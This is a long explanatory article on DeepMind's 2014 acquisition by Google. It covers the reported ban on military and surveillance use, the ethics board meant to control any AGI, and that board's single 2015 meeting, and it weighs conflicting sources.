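# DeepMind's 2014 ban on military use and its attempt to gain independence from Google

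## What was DeepMind, and why did it sell itself to Google?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. As a condition of the sale, Google reportedly agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, and that an ethics board would oversee it. From 2015 to 2021 the founders tried and failed to win the laboratory more independence from Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Google has since sold the merged group's Gemini models to the US military. Neither side has published the contract of sale, so most of what outsiders know about the promises comes from journalists, a biographer and the founders' later remarks.

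### The founders and their aim

Hassabis, the chief executive, grew up in north London and at 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He wrote the hit video game Theme Park, ran a games studio until 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, worked as a software engineer, then wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland on the theory of superintelligent machines. The two met at UCL in 2009, according to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg. Suleyman, the third founder, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist.

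DeepMind was officially founded on 15 November 2010, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in 1843 magazine. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The founders were referring to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI that could do intellectual tasks in general at least as well as a human. A chess program or a translation program does one job, while an AGI could do both and also read physics papers, plan investments and hold a conversation. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and helped to popularise it. The definition is loose and includes no test by which an outsider could tell that somebody had built an AGI, which is a problem for any agreement about who should control one.

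Hassabis presented the company's approach in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence. Earlier researchers had tried either to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring. Hassabis proposed to borrow the brain's general methods of learning without copying its wiring. DeepMind relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program starts with almost no knowledge of a game. It tries moves, receives the score as a reward, adjusts itself to make the moves that raised the score more likely, and tries again. By 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and outplayed humans at several of them, including Pong and Breakout. The result was striking but had little commercial value, and the method uses a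 great deal of computing power because the program has to play so many games.

### A company afraid of its own product

Before DeepMind existed, at least one of its founders, Legg, had thought about the risk that its product might kill everyone. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), a notice by a London futurist, advertised a free public talk that Legg was to give at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009. Legg's outline covered definitions of intelligence and mathematical models of an ideal learning machine, and ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. The notice doesn't include Legg's answer, but he had already argued in writing that even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future was reason to start thinking seriously about the consequences.

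Legg was blunter in 2011, the year after DeepMind's founding. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he had first made as a young engineer and never changed. Legg raised all this with job applicants, partly to see how they reacted, and many found it "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had left her worried about her children's future.

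Hassabis hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, so that the last steps towards AGI would not turn into a race. People sometimes compared this team to the Manhattan Project. This account comes from *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. If a single team built AGI, the team's owner would own the AGI, so the choice of a buyer was a question of safety as well as money.

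Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is among the fullest accounts of DeepMind's history, and it relies heavily on Hassabis, one of the company's sellers. Mallaby talked with him for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book. Mallaby also drew on detractors and rivals, including Suleyman, whom the page describes as estranged from Hassabis.

### Why the laboratory wanted a rich owner

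The first large investor was Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the Singularity Summit. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited there because he wanted one minute with Thiel. He succeeded, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel had told the same conference a year earlier that his biggest worry was that the new technology would take too long to arrive. Elon Musk, who feared AI, also invested. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also advised the company, and Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong tycoon Li Ka-shing.

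This money wasn't enough for the founders' plans. They needed computers on a scale that few start-ups could afford, and had to pay researchers whom Google and Facebook were also trying to hire. Hassabis gave the general reason in an October 2024 telephone interview published by the Nobel Prize organisation (*Demis Hassabis*, 2024). Asked whether it mattered that the work was done inside a private company, he said that new fields need a lot of resources, in DeepMind's case a lot of computers, "so why not tap into private sector".

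DeepMind's accounts from after the sale suggest that the founders' plans needed far more money than their early investors could provide. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, a hundred times what Hodson reports it raised at the start, and lost £282 million. Its revenue that year included £54 million that it billed to other companies in Google's group. In 2019 its administrative expenses reached £717 million against a turnover of £265.5 million, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, and Google waived £1.1 billion of its debts. These figures overstate what DeepMind needed in 2013, because the laboratory had since grown under a rich owner.

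Reports conflict on whether DeepMind was short of money when it sold. Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, describes a funding crisis in January 2014, when venture capital backers went back on their commitments. According to *Book review*, funding was adequate in 2010, but constraints grew until they led to the sale. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis was tired of fundraising. Hodson, however, wrote in 2019 that Hassabis "didn't need to sell", because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a business in which the company would design games to pay for its research.

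Phillips's claim of a sudden crisis, written for an investors' website twelve years after the event, is the weakest of the three. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but not to Hassabis, who refused several requests. The other two versions are compatible, because a company can have enough in the bank for salaries and still see no way to pay for the computers it will want in five years. Hodson's report also helps explain how DeepMind was able to set several conditions on the sale, since a seller that can afford to walk away is in a position to do so.

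### The bargaining of 2013

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Musk may have accidentally prompted the talks when he boasted to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about his investment in DeepMind.

Facebook also wanted to buy the company and offered more money than Google did. According to *Book review*, Hassabis turned down Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The press had earlier reported that Facebook ended the talks. Mallaby's version has the advantage of coming from a witness, but that witness has some interest in being seen as the one who ended them.

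Musk made his own bid for DeepMind early in 2014, reportedly arguing that he wanted to keep it safe for humanity. He had quarrelled with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people, a view that appalled Musk. Mallaby apparently says little about why DeepMind rejected Musk's bid, and other sources disagree over whether Musk or Google offered more autonomy. The LessWrong reviewer attributes the rejection to computing power. Google could credibly promise enough of it, while Musk would have had to raise the money, which looked doubtful without Thiel. The reviewer fairly adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised such sums as independent companies, though with difficulty. No one had done so by 2013. Timing probably counted against Musk as well, because DeepMind and Google had been talking for months by early 2014.

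Even so, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, and wanted its money and computers without its management. DeepMind was to stay in London and run as a separate entity. Suleyman pushed hardest of the founders for a board to oversee ethics and safety. The result, first reported by Hodson, was the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, a contract that London barristers drafted and both companies signed in the year before the sale. It reportedly put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. The ban on military and surveillance use came out of the same negotiations.

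Twelve years later, the deal looks good for DeepMind financially. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without much worry about revenue, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and expecting to lose $14 billion that year. This judgement is made in hindsight and covers only the part of the bargain that Google could fulfil with money.

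### The price

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but did not announce a price. The first press reports put it at about $400 million, and others soon put it at $500 million or more. Hodson gives $600 million and Phillips $650 million.

No public document resolves the spread in reported prices, but currency probably accounts for part of it. City AM puts the price at around £400 million, a figure common in the British press. At the exchange rate of the time, roughly $1.65 to the pound, that is about $660 million, which agrees with the top of the dollar range. Misreading the figure as $400 million would give the bottom. The reports may also differ in what they count. Under an arrangement known as an earn-out, the founders and early employees had to stay for years to receive all their money from the sale, and a total that includes these payments will be higher than one that leaves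 them out.

The early investors did very well on any of these figures. Hodson puts their return at 5,000 per cent and the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016), a notice for a lecture Hassabis gave that year, calls the deal Google's largest European acquisition.

### The people at Google, and the creation of Alphabet

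Five people on Google's side recur in what followed.

- Larry Page, co-founder and chief executive of Google at the time of the sale, was DeepMind's main sympathiser; his father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page once said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.
- Sundar Pichai took over as chief executive of Google in 2015 and of the whole group in December 2019. A review of Mallaby's book, The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, describes him as more commercially minded and less suited to the free rein that Hassabis had enjoyed.
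- David Drummond was the chief legal officer, first of Google and then of the group, until early 2020.
- Kent Walker was Google's general counsel and later its head of global affairs.
- Don Harrison ran corporate development, the department that buys other companies.

Pichai's promotion was part of a reorganisation that Page announced in August 2015. Google would become one of several companies owned by a new holding company, Alphabet. Google kept search, advertising, YouTube and the Android phone system, which earned nearly all the money. Ventures with little connection to that business became separate companies, each with its own chief executive, and Alphabet funded them from Google's profits. They included Calico, which studies ageing, and Fiber, which lays broadband cables. Alphabet called these companies its "bets" because most lost money but a few might one day earn a lot. Page became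 head of Alphabet, and Pichai took charge of Google.

A bet had more freedom than a department of Google, but it still depended on Alphabet for money, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, watched the bets that were losing money. Alphabet put Fiber on hiatus when it became clear that a return would take decades. Hodson reported that by 2019 AI researchers were privately wondering whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too.

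## What did Google promise about military and surveillance use?

Google reportedly made two promises as part of the sale, a ban on certain uses and the ethics board's control of any AGI. The two rest on different sources, and Google could have kept either one while breaking the other, though writers often treat them as a single condition. Accounts of the ban agree that it covered military purposes but differ on whether the second category was intelligence, surveillance or weapons.

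### The reports of January 2014

News reports in January 2014 described an ethics board, not a ban on military use. Just after the sale, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepMind had insisted on the board as a condition. Other outlets repeated this but disagreed about what the board would do. techyes' *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*, a copy of an article from The Verge, describes a joint board of Google and DeepMind that would set rules for what Google could do with the technology. Jason Inofuentes of Ars Technica, quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, wrote that the board would have authority over how Google put AI research into practice. According to the SFGate report that prompted SelfAwarePatterns' *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), the board would oversee DeepMind's own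 projects.

A board that makes rules for Google would protect DeepMind's work from Google, while one that oversees DeepMind's projects would monitor DeepMind itself. Taken literally, Inofuentes's version would also cover AI research that Google had done without DeepMind, and it is hard to imagine Google conceding that to a company of 50 to 75 people. All three outlets credited The Information, so their agreement that there was to be a board counts as one piece of evidence. None of the three descriptions lists forbidden uses.

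### Why people thought of weapons

Commentators thought of weapons anyway because of Google's other acquisitions. In December 2013 alone, it had bought seven robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked, not very seriously, whether Google was building an AI-powered robot army or something like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They acknowledged that this might just be gossip prompted by a lack of information, and that Google might simply want a better search engine.

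Lin and Selinger, both professional ethicists, found the board itself more unnerving than the robots. They wondered what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. They didn't claim to know whether it was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to prevent human extinction. They compared DeepMind to a gun seller who first wants to know that the buyer will be responsible.

Google had just acquired a military contractor when DeepMind asked it for an ethics board, which helps explain why a clause in a corporate takeover became news. The request might otherwise have seemed unusual, but it now looked like a warning from people who knew Google's plans.

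There was little sign that DeepMind would work on robots, though. The Verge cited a Recode report that DeepMind's staff would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer in search, rather than Andy Rubin, who ran Google's robotics business. DeepMind's earlier projects reportedly included a recommendation system for online shops and some work on images. *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, from the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics, also placed the team in search. Its author still thought the ethics board was the most striking element of the deal.

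*Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), a post on Harvard University's blog site two days after Google confirmed the purchase, welcomed the board and argued that society should take it as a prompt to speed up its own ethical and legal thinking. The next day the blogger added what looked like another sign of Google's direction. Google was selling its phone maker Motorola but keeping Motorola's advanced projects group of about 100 people, led by Regina Dugan, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

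The SelfAwarePatterns post expresses pleasant surprise that SFGate discussed drones that make the decision to kill, rather than machines rising against their makers, a fear the post treats as largely imaginary. DeepMind's founders had that fear too, as Legg's estimates of the chance of extinction show. So there were two separate worries in 2014. The ban addressed what people would do with AI, and the board's control of AGI mostly addressed what AI itself might do.

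### Hassabis's own description of the ban

The best evidence for the ban is Hassabis's description of the acquisition agreement: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Hassabis negotiated the sale, so he was in a position to know, but his statement reaches the public through a critic, Turner, who quotes it in the 2026 essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

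Turner doesn't say when or on what occasion Hassabis made the remark. If it was within a year or two of the sale, the terms would have been fresh in his mind, but he would also have had a motive to make them sound strong, since he was recruiting academics who might dislike military work. If it was much later, he may have been relying on memory. Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its deal with the Pentagon, was accusing Hassabis of breaking the promise, and had a reason to pick the broadest version available. Hassabis was also presumably summarising the contract in conversation, not reading from it. These problems cast little doubt on whether there was a ban, but they make the exact words of the quotation, "intelligence" in particular, less reliable.

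### The agreement about AGI

The other promise became public in 2019, when Hodson reported on the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. He cited "a person familiar with the transaction", who told him that the agreement existed, that the ethics board was not a cosmetic concession, and that it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most valuable and potentially most harmful technology. A second anonymous source, close to both companies, told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". That statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agreement existed.

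The account of the agreement's terms therefore comes mainly from one unnamed person. This person is unlikely to have invented the whole thing, given the contract's formal title and the detail about senior barristers in London. The claim about solid legal backing deserves more caution, because it is an opinion about the contract's strength that somebody on DeepMind's side would be most likely to hold.

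According to Hodson, the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever it was created. It was part of an arrangement that would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. Google could presumably still do so with somebody's consent, but Hodson doesn't report whose. The word "core" suggests that the agreement would not cover some technology connected with an AGI, such as a product built on top of it.

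Later writers made the agreement sound stronger than Hodson had. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates* said the board had "sole control", though its headline said DeepMind itself would have control. A 2021 article in The Verge, copied on the site thevergetoday, said the board had "ownership" of any AGI, but also said that the board's nature, scope and membership had always been unclear. Hodson had reported neither sole control nor ownership. The difference matters in practice because a board that included Google's people might have voted for whatever Google wanted.

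Hodson doesn't mention a ban on military use, although his article is the fullest account of the agreement. His source may not have told him about the ban, or the ban may have been in a different document. The quotation from Hassabis is about the acquisition agreement, while Hodson describes a separate contract.

The two promises would also have worked differently. The ban ruled out certain uses in advance and would have applied from the first day to any product, however modest. The Review Agreement set out who would make decisions about an AGI, so it would have no effect until somebody built one. For example, the ban would stop Google from selling an air force a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, but the Review Agreement wouldn't cover the program because it is nowhere near an AGI. If DeepMind built an AGI and Google seized it from the board to design medicines, Google would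 be breaking the Review Agreement but not the ban. With no agreed test for AGI, the two companies could also have argued for years about whether the Review Agreement applied yet.

### TIME's three versions, and Mallaby's

In an August 2024 article about a staff letter against military contracts, TIME reported that DeepMind's leaders had extracted a promise from Google that their technology would never be used for "military or surveillance purposes". The magazine had a copy of the letter and spoke to five people who knew about it, but it did not attribute the promise to anyone. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* repeated the phrase while covering TIME's story, but added no evidence for the promise.

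The same journalist, Billy Perrigo, asked Hassabis about the pledge the following spring. The introduction to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) refers to a pledge about "military or weapons purposes". In the interview, Perrigo asked about a contract under which Google "wouldn't use your technology for military purposes", with no second category. Perrigo's three versions in about eight months suggest that he was paraphrasing from memory or other coverage rather than copying from a document.

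Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, given that militaries now buy DeepMind's technology. Hassabis said "No, I don't think so", adding that the world had become more dangerous and that "we've updated things recently". He could have ended the discussion by saying that there had never been a contract with a term about military use. He didn't, which is fairly good evidence that there was one. His reply is poor evidence for the term's wording, since people in interviews rarely stop to correct the preamble to a question, and TIME condensed and edited the conversation.

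TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview Mallaby gave about his book, describes safety as a formal condition of the sale. Mallaby had spent many hours with Hassabis, so the claim probably comes from a named participant in the sale. But "safety" could mean the ban, the board's control of AGI or both, so the summary doesn't show how either was worded.

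The word "military" has the best support. It appears in the sentence from Hassabis and in all of TIME's versions, and Hassabis did not dispute it when Perrigo used it in speaking to him. The second category is much less certain.

### What each wording would forbid

The wording makes a large practical difference. The table applies the four reported wordings to six possible uses, taking each word in its ordinary sense. The last column covers Perrigo's question to Hassabis, which was only about military purposes.

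| Use of DeepMind's technology | Military or intelligence | Military or surveillance | Military or weapons | Military only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an army's missile | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Planning an army's fuel deliveries | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sorting intercepted phone calls for a civilian spy agency | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
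| Summarising foreign newspapers for a civilian spy agency | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recognising faces in the street for the police | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Firing a weapon from a police drone | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Whether an agency counts as "military" depends on how its country organises its government. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ both intercept communications, but the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, while GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. A ban on military uses alone would plausibly cover the NSA but not GCHQ. Adding "intelligence" to the ban covers both.

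"Intelligence" and "surveillance" overlap, but intelligence is a government activity that often doesn't involve watching anyone, while surveillance is also carried out by police forces, employers and shops. Critics use the word for advertising companies too, and Google earns most of its money from advertising that relies on personal data. If the contract does ban "surveillance", Google's lawyers would almost certainly have wanted a definition that excluded its own business. No account of the contract mentions one, which is some reason to think that "surveillance" was a journalist's paraphrase of "intelligence", though it is far from proof.

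All four wordings include "military", so the ban would have covered much more than weapons. Armies put a lot of effort into transport, maintenance, recruitment and office work, and Google could not have sold DeepMind's technology for any of it.

### Whom did the ban bind?

All four wordings leave open how far the ban reached. There are at least three ways to read it:

- **The technology reading.** The ban follows DeepMind's technology wherever it goes, whoever has it.
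- **The organisation reading.** The ban binds DeepMind as an organisation. Its staff may not do military work, but other people may put what they build to military use.
- **The approval reading.** The ban covers only uses that DeepMind approves. DeepMind may not give its approval to a military use, but a use that nobody brings to it for approval falls outside the ban.

The sources offer some support for each reading. Hassabis's phrase "coming out of DeepMind" and TIME's 2024 wording of the promise both fit the technology reading. But the same TIME article says the AI division had "pledged to never work on military technology", which is a promise about what DeepMind's own people do. At a staff meeting in June 2024, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim similarly told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's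 customers had to obey Google's terms of service, according to notes that TIME reviewed. However, she was answering a question about current policy ten years after the sale, so her answer is weak evidence about the contract.

No source states the approval reading outright, but it would fit early reports of a board that made rules for Google's use of the technology, since somebody would have had to apply those rules to particular requests. One DeepMind employee also told TIME in April 2024 that defence contracts weren't "really our decision any more", which implies that they once were.

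An example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose DeepMind invents an algorithm that, like the Atari program, learns to play a game by trial and error from the score. It publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone use it. An army's engineers download the code, replace the game with an air combat simulator, and replace the score with points for getting behind an enemy aircraft and staying there. After millions of simulated fights, they have a program that can fly a drone in battle, and nobody at DeepMind or Google knows about it.

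On the technology reading, this breaks the ban because technology from DeepMind now serves a military purpose. But it is hard to say who broke it. The army never signed the contract, Google did nothing, and DeepMind's only relevant act was to publish its research. Taken strictly, this reading would have required DeepMind to stop publishing, which it did not do. It is also unclear what counts as the technology. If it means only the code, the army's engineers could write their own version from DeepMind's paper without breaking the ban, but if it includes the idea, the ban would cover something anyone can learn from a journal.

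If the ban applies only to DeepMind as an organisation, nobody has broken it. DeepMind's staff wrote a program that plays games, and the military work happened somewhere else. They would break the ban if they helped the engineers doing that work adapt the program for combat.

If the promise is read as being about approval, the answer is less certain. The army never asked DeepMind for permission and DeepMind never gave it, so there appears to be no breach. However, a licence that permits every use looks like approval given in advance. A strict reader could argue that DeepMind approved the drone when it chose the licence, and should have chosen one that excluded armies.

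The results would differ if DeepMind kept the algorithm private and Google's cloud business sold it to the army as a service. On the technology reading, Google would clearly have broken its promise. The organisation reading would still allow the sale, as long as DeepMind's staff took no part in it. On the approval reading, the answer would depend on whether Google had to ask DeepMind first, and no account of the contract settles that. The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics* reported in 2024 that the US Air Force was testing DeepMind's technology for AI co-pilots. Whether that broke the promise depends on which reading is right, and possibly on how the Air Force obtained the technology.

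Hassabis has made one remark relevant to the published algorithm. He told Perrigo in 2025 that once a model is open source, "the whole world can use it for anything". He was talking about rival models such as DeepSeek and Llama, and he contrasted such commodities with the "bespoke" work his own staff would choose to do. That contrast best fits the organisation reading. But by then he was defending Google's sales to governments, so the remark is weak evidence of what he negotiated in 2013.

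The most likely intention is probably a limited form of the technology reading, in which the ban covered whatever DeepMind or Google supplied to others but not what strangers did with published research. This fits Hassabis's words and doesn't require anyone to control what armies read. It also makes sense of the bargain, since the danger in selling to Google was that Google would sell the technology on. There is still some case for the organisation reading, because Google was about to own DeepMind and a promise never to order DeepMind's researchers to do military work would have been worth having.

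### What remains unpublished

These questions can't be settled without the text of the contract, which neither company has released. The published accounts also don't give the ban's intended duration. TIME used the word "never", and Hassabis's sentence has no end date, but a short summary would probably omit an expiry date even if the contract had one.

It is also unknown whether the 2014 contract allowed any exceptions to the ban on military use. Armies run hospitals and deliver aid after earthquakes, and a ban on all military purposes would rule out helping with either. Cyber defence is harder to classify, because the same tools protect a bank and a defence ministry. Hassabis told Perrigo that he saw cyber defence and biosecurity as areas where Google DeepMind might have a moral duty to help.

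The accounts also leave out who could change the ban. The two parties to a contract can normally amend it by agreement, and from January 2014 one party, Google, owned the other. The founders may have had a personal right to object, or the ethics board may have had to consent, but nobody has reported either. Perrigo wrote in 2025 that the pledge "is no more", but didn't say how or when it ended. When Hassabis replied that "we" had updated things recently, he may have meant Google's AI Principles, the company-wide policy that Google had rewritten that February. If so, he didn't explain what had happened to the contract.

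## What became of the ethics board and the other oversight panels?

The contract is still secret, but more is known about the ethics board. People who knew about its first meeting later described it to journalists, though nobody has described a second.

### The meeting at SpaceX

Before selling the company to Google, DeepMind's founders insisted on an independent board of technologists and ethicists, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues. The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. It met in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. The article's account of the meeting relies on three people familiar with it.

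ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer copy of the same article, names many of those present. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chairman, Eric Schmidt, came from Google. DeepMind's founders attended, as did Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. Ord was the only ethicist named, and Page, Brin and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to restrain.

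Musk was an odd choice of host, because he no longer had a stake in DeepMind and had tried to stop the sale. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes an hour-long Skype call that Musk and a friend made to Hassabis from a party in Los Angeles. Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Page nevertheless agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member.

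The founders told the meeting that they were pressing on with their work but knew it carried serious risks. In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman then warned that AI could cause a surge in disinformation, and that as it replaced jobs, the public would accuse Google of stealing their livelihoods. He thought Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work by funding a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

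Neither account of the meeting includes a proposal, a vote or a set of rules for the board to adopt, so it may have had nothing formal to decide. Neither mentions military use, despite the 2014 ban. The participants argued about whether the danger was serious. Those who thought it was were asking skeptics to give away a lot of money, and it isn't surprising that they failed. Musk concluded, in Isaacson's paraphrase, that the council was "basically bullsh-t".

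### Why Musk could not stay on the board

OpenAI, a rival laboratory that Musk helped to found, launched before the end of 2015. Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion to it, and at least two of these backers had attended the SpaceX meeting. OpenAI soon hired Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, from Google.

This meant Musk could not serve as an overseer. To judge whether DeepMind's work was safe, a board member would need to know which methods were working, what the lab planned to try next and how close it thought it was to AGI. A competitor would want the same information. Any vote by Musk to slow DeepMind down would also have helped OpenAI, and nobody could have known whether he was acting out of concern for safety or to help OpenAI. Hoffman had the same conflict of interest.

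Hassabis felt cheated. In a passage from *The Infinity Machine* quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they listened to DeepMind's plans "and then used what they had heard to double-cross him". This is probably close to Hassabis's own account.

Musk may have been planning a rival before he heard DeepMind's presentation at SpaceX, or he may have started planning one because of it. Metz and colleagues date Musk's quarrel with Page to a birthday party in July 2015, and the dinner with Sam Altman that led to OpenAI to a few weeks later. The SpaceX meeting took place about a month after the party. In Isaacson's account, the useless meeting prompted Musk to look for other ways to counter Google. But Isaacson places the meeting before a conversation Musk had with President Obama in May 2015, which can't be right if the meeting took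 place in August. He also dates the birthday quarrel to 2013. The New York Times gives an exact date and cites three people for its account of the meeting, so its chronology is safer, though it doesn't settle what Musk intended going into the meeting.

### The Guardian's questions

None of this was public at the time. In January 2017, on the third anniversary of the sale, Hurn (2017) wrote in the Guardian article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that senior people at DeepMind had confirmed the board's existence and cited it as evidence that the company was leading the way on ethics. However, they had consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed, or even whether it had met.

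The Guardian had asked both companies about the board several times since the sale and had received one on-the-record answer, reproduced in *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of the Guardian article. At a January 2016 press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said its purpose for now was to educate its members. He said nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, but DeepMind might talk about such things more publicly in future.

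By then, five months had passed since the SpaceX meeting, and OpenAI had launched. If Hassabis meant the board that met at SpaceX, it had held one meeting, which ended in disagreement, and one of its members had gone on to found a rival. In that case, "progressing very well" was too favorable a description. His remark about educating members is more plausible, since the founders had spent the August meeting explaining the risks to Page and Schmidt.

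DeepMind had some reason to keep the board members' names secret. If named, they would have faced lobbying and constant press questions, and might have spoken less freely. But that doesn't explain why DeepMind refused to confirm that the board had met, since confirming this would not have identified anyone.

### One board or two?

In 2019, Hodson's article in 1843 magazine seemed to answer some of The Guardian's questions. His sources said that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave a board legal control of any AGI, and that the three founders sat on it. Hodson wrote about the board in the present tense, but in 2023 journalists writing about Musk described a board that had met only once.

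| Account | People named | Meetings | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis in January 2016, in *Deep Mind* | None; "an internal board" | Convened, number not given | Educating its members, for the time being |
| Hodson, 2019 | DeepMind's three founders | None mentioned | Legal control of DeepMind's core AGI technology |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk, Page, Hassabis, Schmidt and Hoffman | One | A "safety council" |
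| ABS News Service, 2023 | Page, Brin, Schmidt, Hoffman, Ord, Musk and Suleyman | One | Ensuring that the technology did no harm |

The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that there was one board and it existed mostly on paper. Until DeepMind built an AGI, the board could keep its legal rights without ever meeting. Hodson's sources and the later journalists would then both be right, because the sources were describing what the contract allowed and the journalists were describing what the board did.

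There may also have been two boards. Musk, Hoffman and Ord worked for neither Google nor DeepMind, so "internal" is an odd description of a board that included them. After Musk left, DeepMind could have replaced the SpaceX group with a smaller panel of its founders and Google's executives, and Hodson's sources and Hassabis could both have meant that panel. But nobody has reported that DeepMind set up a second panel, and The New York Times wrote that the ethics board never had a second meeting.

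That sentence is less well supported than it seems. The reporters interviewed more than 80 people for the article but don't attribute this claim to any of them. Isaacson presumably got his version from Musk, who was unlikely to hear about a meeting held without him. Hodson's sources described the board's membership and powers but didn't mention anything it had done.

A single dormant board seems more likely, because that explanation doesn't require a second, unreported body. Such a board would have been of little use to the founders. Its members can change without outsiders noticing, and nobody has published the membership after 2015 or the rules for appointing and removing members. It's also unknown whether the two companies ever formally dissolved the board or whether the agreement behind it is still in force.

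### A research unit for ethics

DeepMind's next public step on ethics was to launch a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. It would do its own research and fund research by others, drawing on the humanities and social sciences as well as DeepMind's engineers.

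A group of outside fellows would advise it. Gizmodo named four of them: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and Christiana Figueres, who led the climate campaign Mission 2020. Their names were public from the start, unlike those of the ethics board's members.

Legassick and Harding wrote that DeepMind began from the premise that all applications of AI should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners often use about autonomous weapons. As a rule for weapons, this is weaker than the 2014 ban, because an army could use AI to pick targets and still comply as long as a person decided whether to fire.

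The unit and its fellows could study and criticise DeepMind's projects, but the launch announcement didn't give them authority over those projects or say that anyone had to wait for their approval. Gizmodo's reporter called the launch nice and even well-intentioned, but asked what the 2014 ethics board had done in the three and a half years since the sale.

### The panel that watched DeepMind Health

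Outsiders inspected DeepMind's work and published their findings in one case, which concerned hospitals. That case is the best available evidence of how DeepMind and Google treated independent oversight in practice.

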